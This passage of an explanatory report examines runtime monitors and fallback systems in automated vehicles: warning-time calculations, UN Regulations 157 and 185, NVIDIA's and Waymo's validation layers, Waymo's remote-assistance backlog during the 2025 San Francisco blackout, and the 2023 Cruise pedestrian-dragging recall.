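The driving monitors tested in simulation give much less warning than that, about a second on average for the SRP probe of Liang and colleagues. Suppose a car traveling at 50 km/h gets a 1.2-second warning of a collision with a stationary object. The object is then about 17 meters away, and hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², stops the car in about 12 meters. That leaves 5 meters, or about a third of a second, to decide and to build up brake pressure.

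An automated fallback could just about do this. If it starts braking after a delay d, with a warning time T and deceleration a, it can stop in time from any speed up to

v = 2a(T − d).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car can stop before reaching the object only if it is traveling at 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) or less. Braking still helps at higher speeds, since a car traveling at 80 km/h would hit the object at about 47 km/h, with roughly a third of its original kinetic energy.

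A driver who needs 2.25 seconds, the average for urgent situations, would first touch the controls about a second after the collision. A remote helper would also be too late. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US remote assistance centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Sending the question and receiving the answer would take 0.3 to 0.5 of the 1.2 seconds before the collision, leaving the helper 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to understand the scene and respond.

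A warning this short is therefore useful only for an automatic response. Even then, because some alarms are false, braking hard at every one could cause rear-end collisions. A more cautious design could ease off the accelerator and prepare the brakes at the first alarm, then brake hard only if a second check, such as a radar reading, confirms the danger.

### Predicting disengagements

Some earlier research aimed to give warnings early enough for a person to react. A disengagement is the moment when automated driving ends and a human driver takes over, and test fleets record many of them. Advani and colleagues describe two studies in which Kuhn and colleagues trained models to anticipate disengagements. One study used the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected, treating the driving system as a black box. The other used the sequence of planned paths.

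The Technical University of Munich, where the group worked, announced in 2021 that its method could warn of critical situations seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. The data came from about 2,500 situations in which drivers of BMW test cars had intervened. Seven seconds is near the low end of the time a distracted driver needs to take over, and far longer than the two-second window in which Liang and colleagues counted alarms.

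The two results aren't directly comparable. A cautious test driver may disengage the system because of a busy junction, which is visible long before the car reaches it. A collision caused by a late change in the plan may give no sign seven seconds earlier. Accuracy also depends on how many normal situations the test includes. If 85% accuracy meant that the monitor was wrong in 15% of normal situations, and a car met one normal situation a minute, the monitor would raise about nine false alarms an hour. This kind of monitor seems better suited to prompting a driver to pay attention than to requiring an immediate takeover.

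### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk maneuver, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It then slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over. After a severe failure, it may start this maneuver immediately.

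For events the system can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never reacts. At 60 km/h, this requires about 14 seconds of warning, to allow for ten seconds of waiting and about four seconds of braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, it requires 19 seconds. A failure monitor with a two-second horizon can't warn that early. For an imminent collision, the regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency maneuver by itself, and a short warning could help with that.

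Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved broader rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

As of early December 2026, the new regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries on July 30. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The drafters were still changing the fallback requirements, the part that matters most here, in the final version of June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

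A parallel text applies to countries that use a different UN agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary in *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. A company that relies on a runtime monitor would presumably have to defend it in its safety case.

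### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs two driving systems side by side. NVIDIA describes one as a safety-certified system for perception and planning, and the other as an end-to-end system that runs its Alpamayo model, whose written explanations were discussed earlier. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows the car's controls receiving either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The diagram also includes boxes for "anomalies and uncertainty" and safety guardrails.

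Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in January 2026 that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" makes the car "go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026). The design resembles the Simplex arrangement described earlier, with the conventional system as the fallback. But a conventional planner for city traffic is much harder to verify than a pendulum controller.

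If the evaluator relied on confidence alone, it would tend to miss confident mistakes, which is also the main weakness of the uncertainty scores described earlier. The guardrails could catch some of these mistakes. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. A rule that checks for an obstacle in the planned path doesn't depend on the learned model's confidence, though it does depend on detecting the obstacle.

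Switching to the fallback may also be difficult. If the learned model's confidence drops while it is halfway through passing a parked truck on the left, a fallback that would normally wait behind the truck can no longer do so. It needs a plan that is safe from the car's current position, and knowing which maneuver the learned model had begun may help.

NVIDIA's documents don't report how often the evaluator switches, how many bad plans it misses or how many good ones it rejects. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses the software, was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. That rating covers the car's crash protection and driver assistance, such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but it doesn't measure whether the evaluator picks the right plan. Safety certification doesn't show this either, and NVIDIA's own safety report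 notes that hazards can arise even when a system works as designed.

### Waymo's validation layer and remote helpers

Waymo's cars have no driver, so they depend on onboard checks and remote help. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a generative model proposes trajectories and a separate validation layer on the car verifies them. The model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which make it possible to check a trajectory while the car is driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the validation layer is AI-based. It checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" when a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

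Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is less clear how independent its errors are from the planner's. According to the 2025 post, the same decoder generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the planner and the layer both rely on perception that has missed a pedestrian, both may accept the same bad path. Neither post gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the layer. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but that figure covers the whole service and doesn't measure the layer's contribution.

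Remote assistance deals with slower problems, where the car sends a question to a human helper, who gives advice instead of steering. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 43 cars per helper.

That ratio works only if cars rarely need help at the same moment. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how often their helpers intervene, none disclosed it. All seven told him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. A handoff to a person can therefore introduce a new error, and the car still has to check the advice against what its sensors detect.

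### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some ask a remote helper for confirmation and wait for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

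Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests for help began to greatly exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

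In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency counts 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage itself, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

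Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A simple calculation supports the view that the number of helpers and the timing of requests matter as much as the cars' own judgment. It uses 70 helpers, 3,000 cars and two invented figures: each request takes a helper 30 seconds, and each car normally makes one request per hour of driving. The helpers can then answer 140 requests a minute and normally receive 50, so they are busy only about a third of the time.

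Now suppose 800 of the cars enter a blackout and each has a new question after every four minutes of driving. They alone would generate 200 requests a minute if they got immediate answers. Because waiting cars don't send new requests, the system settles where requests match capacity. With W as the average time in minutes from question to answer,

800/(4 + W) + 2,200/(60 + W) = 140,

which gives a W of about 3.6 minutes. Helpers who had been idle most of the time would now keep every car waiting for longer than the two minutes that count as a stoppage, including cars in other cities.

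The false-alarm rate of a single car's monitor doesn't predict how many cars will request help at once. Requests could be very rare when averaged over a year, but a blackout, a flood or a new road layout triggers them in many cars at the same time. A threshold calibrated on ordinary driving is also least reliable in these conditions. Stopped cars can then block one another. According to a commentary by Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

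Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they make fewer requests. Letting the cars decide more for themselves reduces handoffs, but it also relies more on the onboard checks. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, while Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issues that the proceeding should address.

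### When the fallback does the harm

The waiting cars in San Francisco blocked the road by staying where they were. Two years earlier, a Cruise robotaxi in the same city injured a person by moving out of the way.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters). In its recall notice to the US road safety regulator the following month, Cruise explained that the software had classified the crash as a side collision, and that it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after that type of crash. The recall covered 950 cars, and the new software keeps the car stationary after a crash like this one.

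The fallback carried out its maneuver correctly, but for the wrong type of event. An alarm that reported only "collision" wouldn't have helped, because the right response after a minor side impact is the opposite of the right response with a person under the car. Choosing between them required a correct label, or at least some doubt about the label. In terms of the earlier loss calculation, moving the car has an enormous loss if someone is underneath, so even a small probability of that should keep it still.

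Staying still also had little downside at that moment, because the car had already stopped and a remote helper could have taken a minute to look through its cameras before letting it move. Waiting is much worse when a car is blocking an ambulance and hundreds of other cars are also waiting for a helper.
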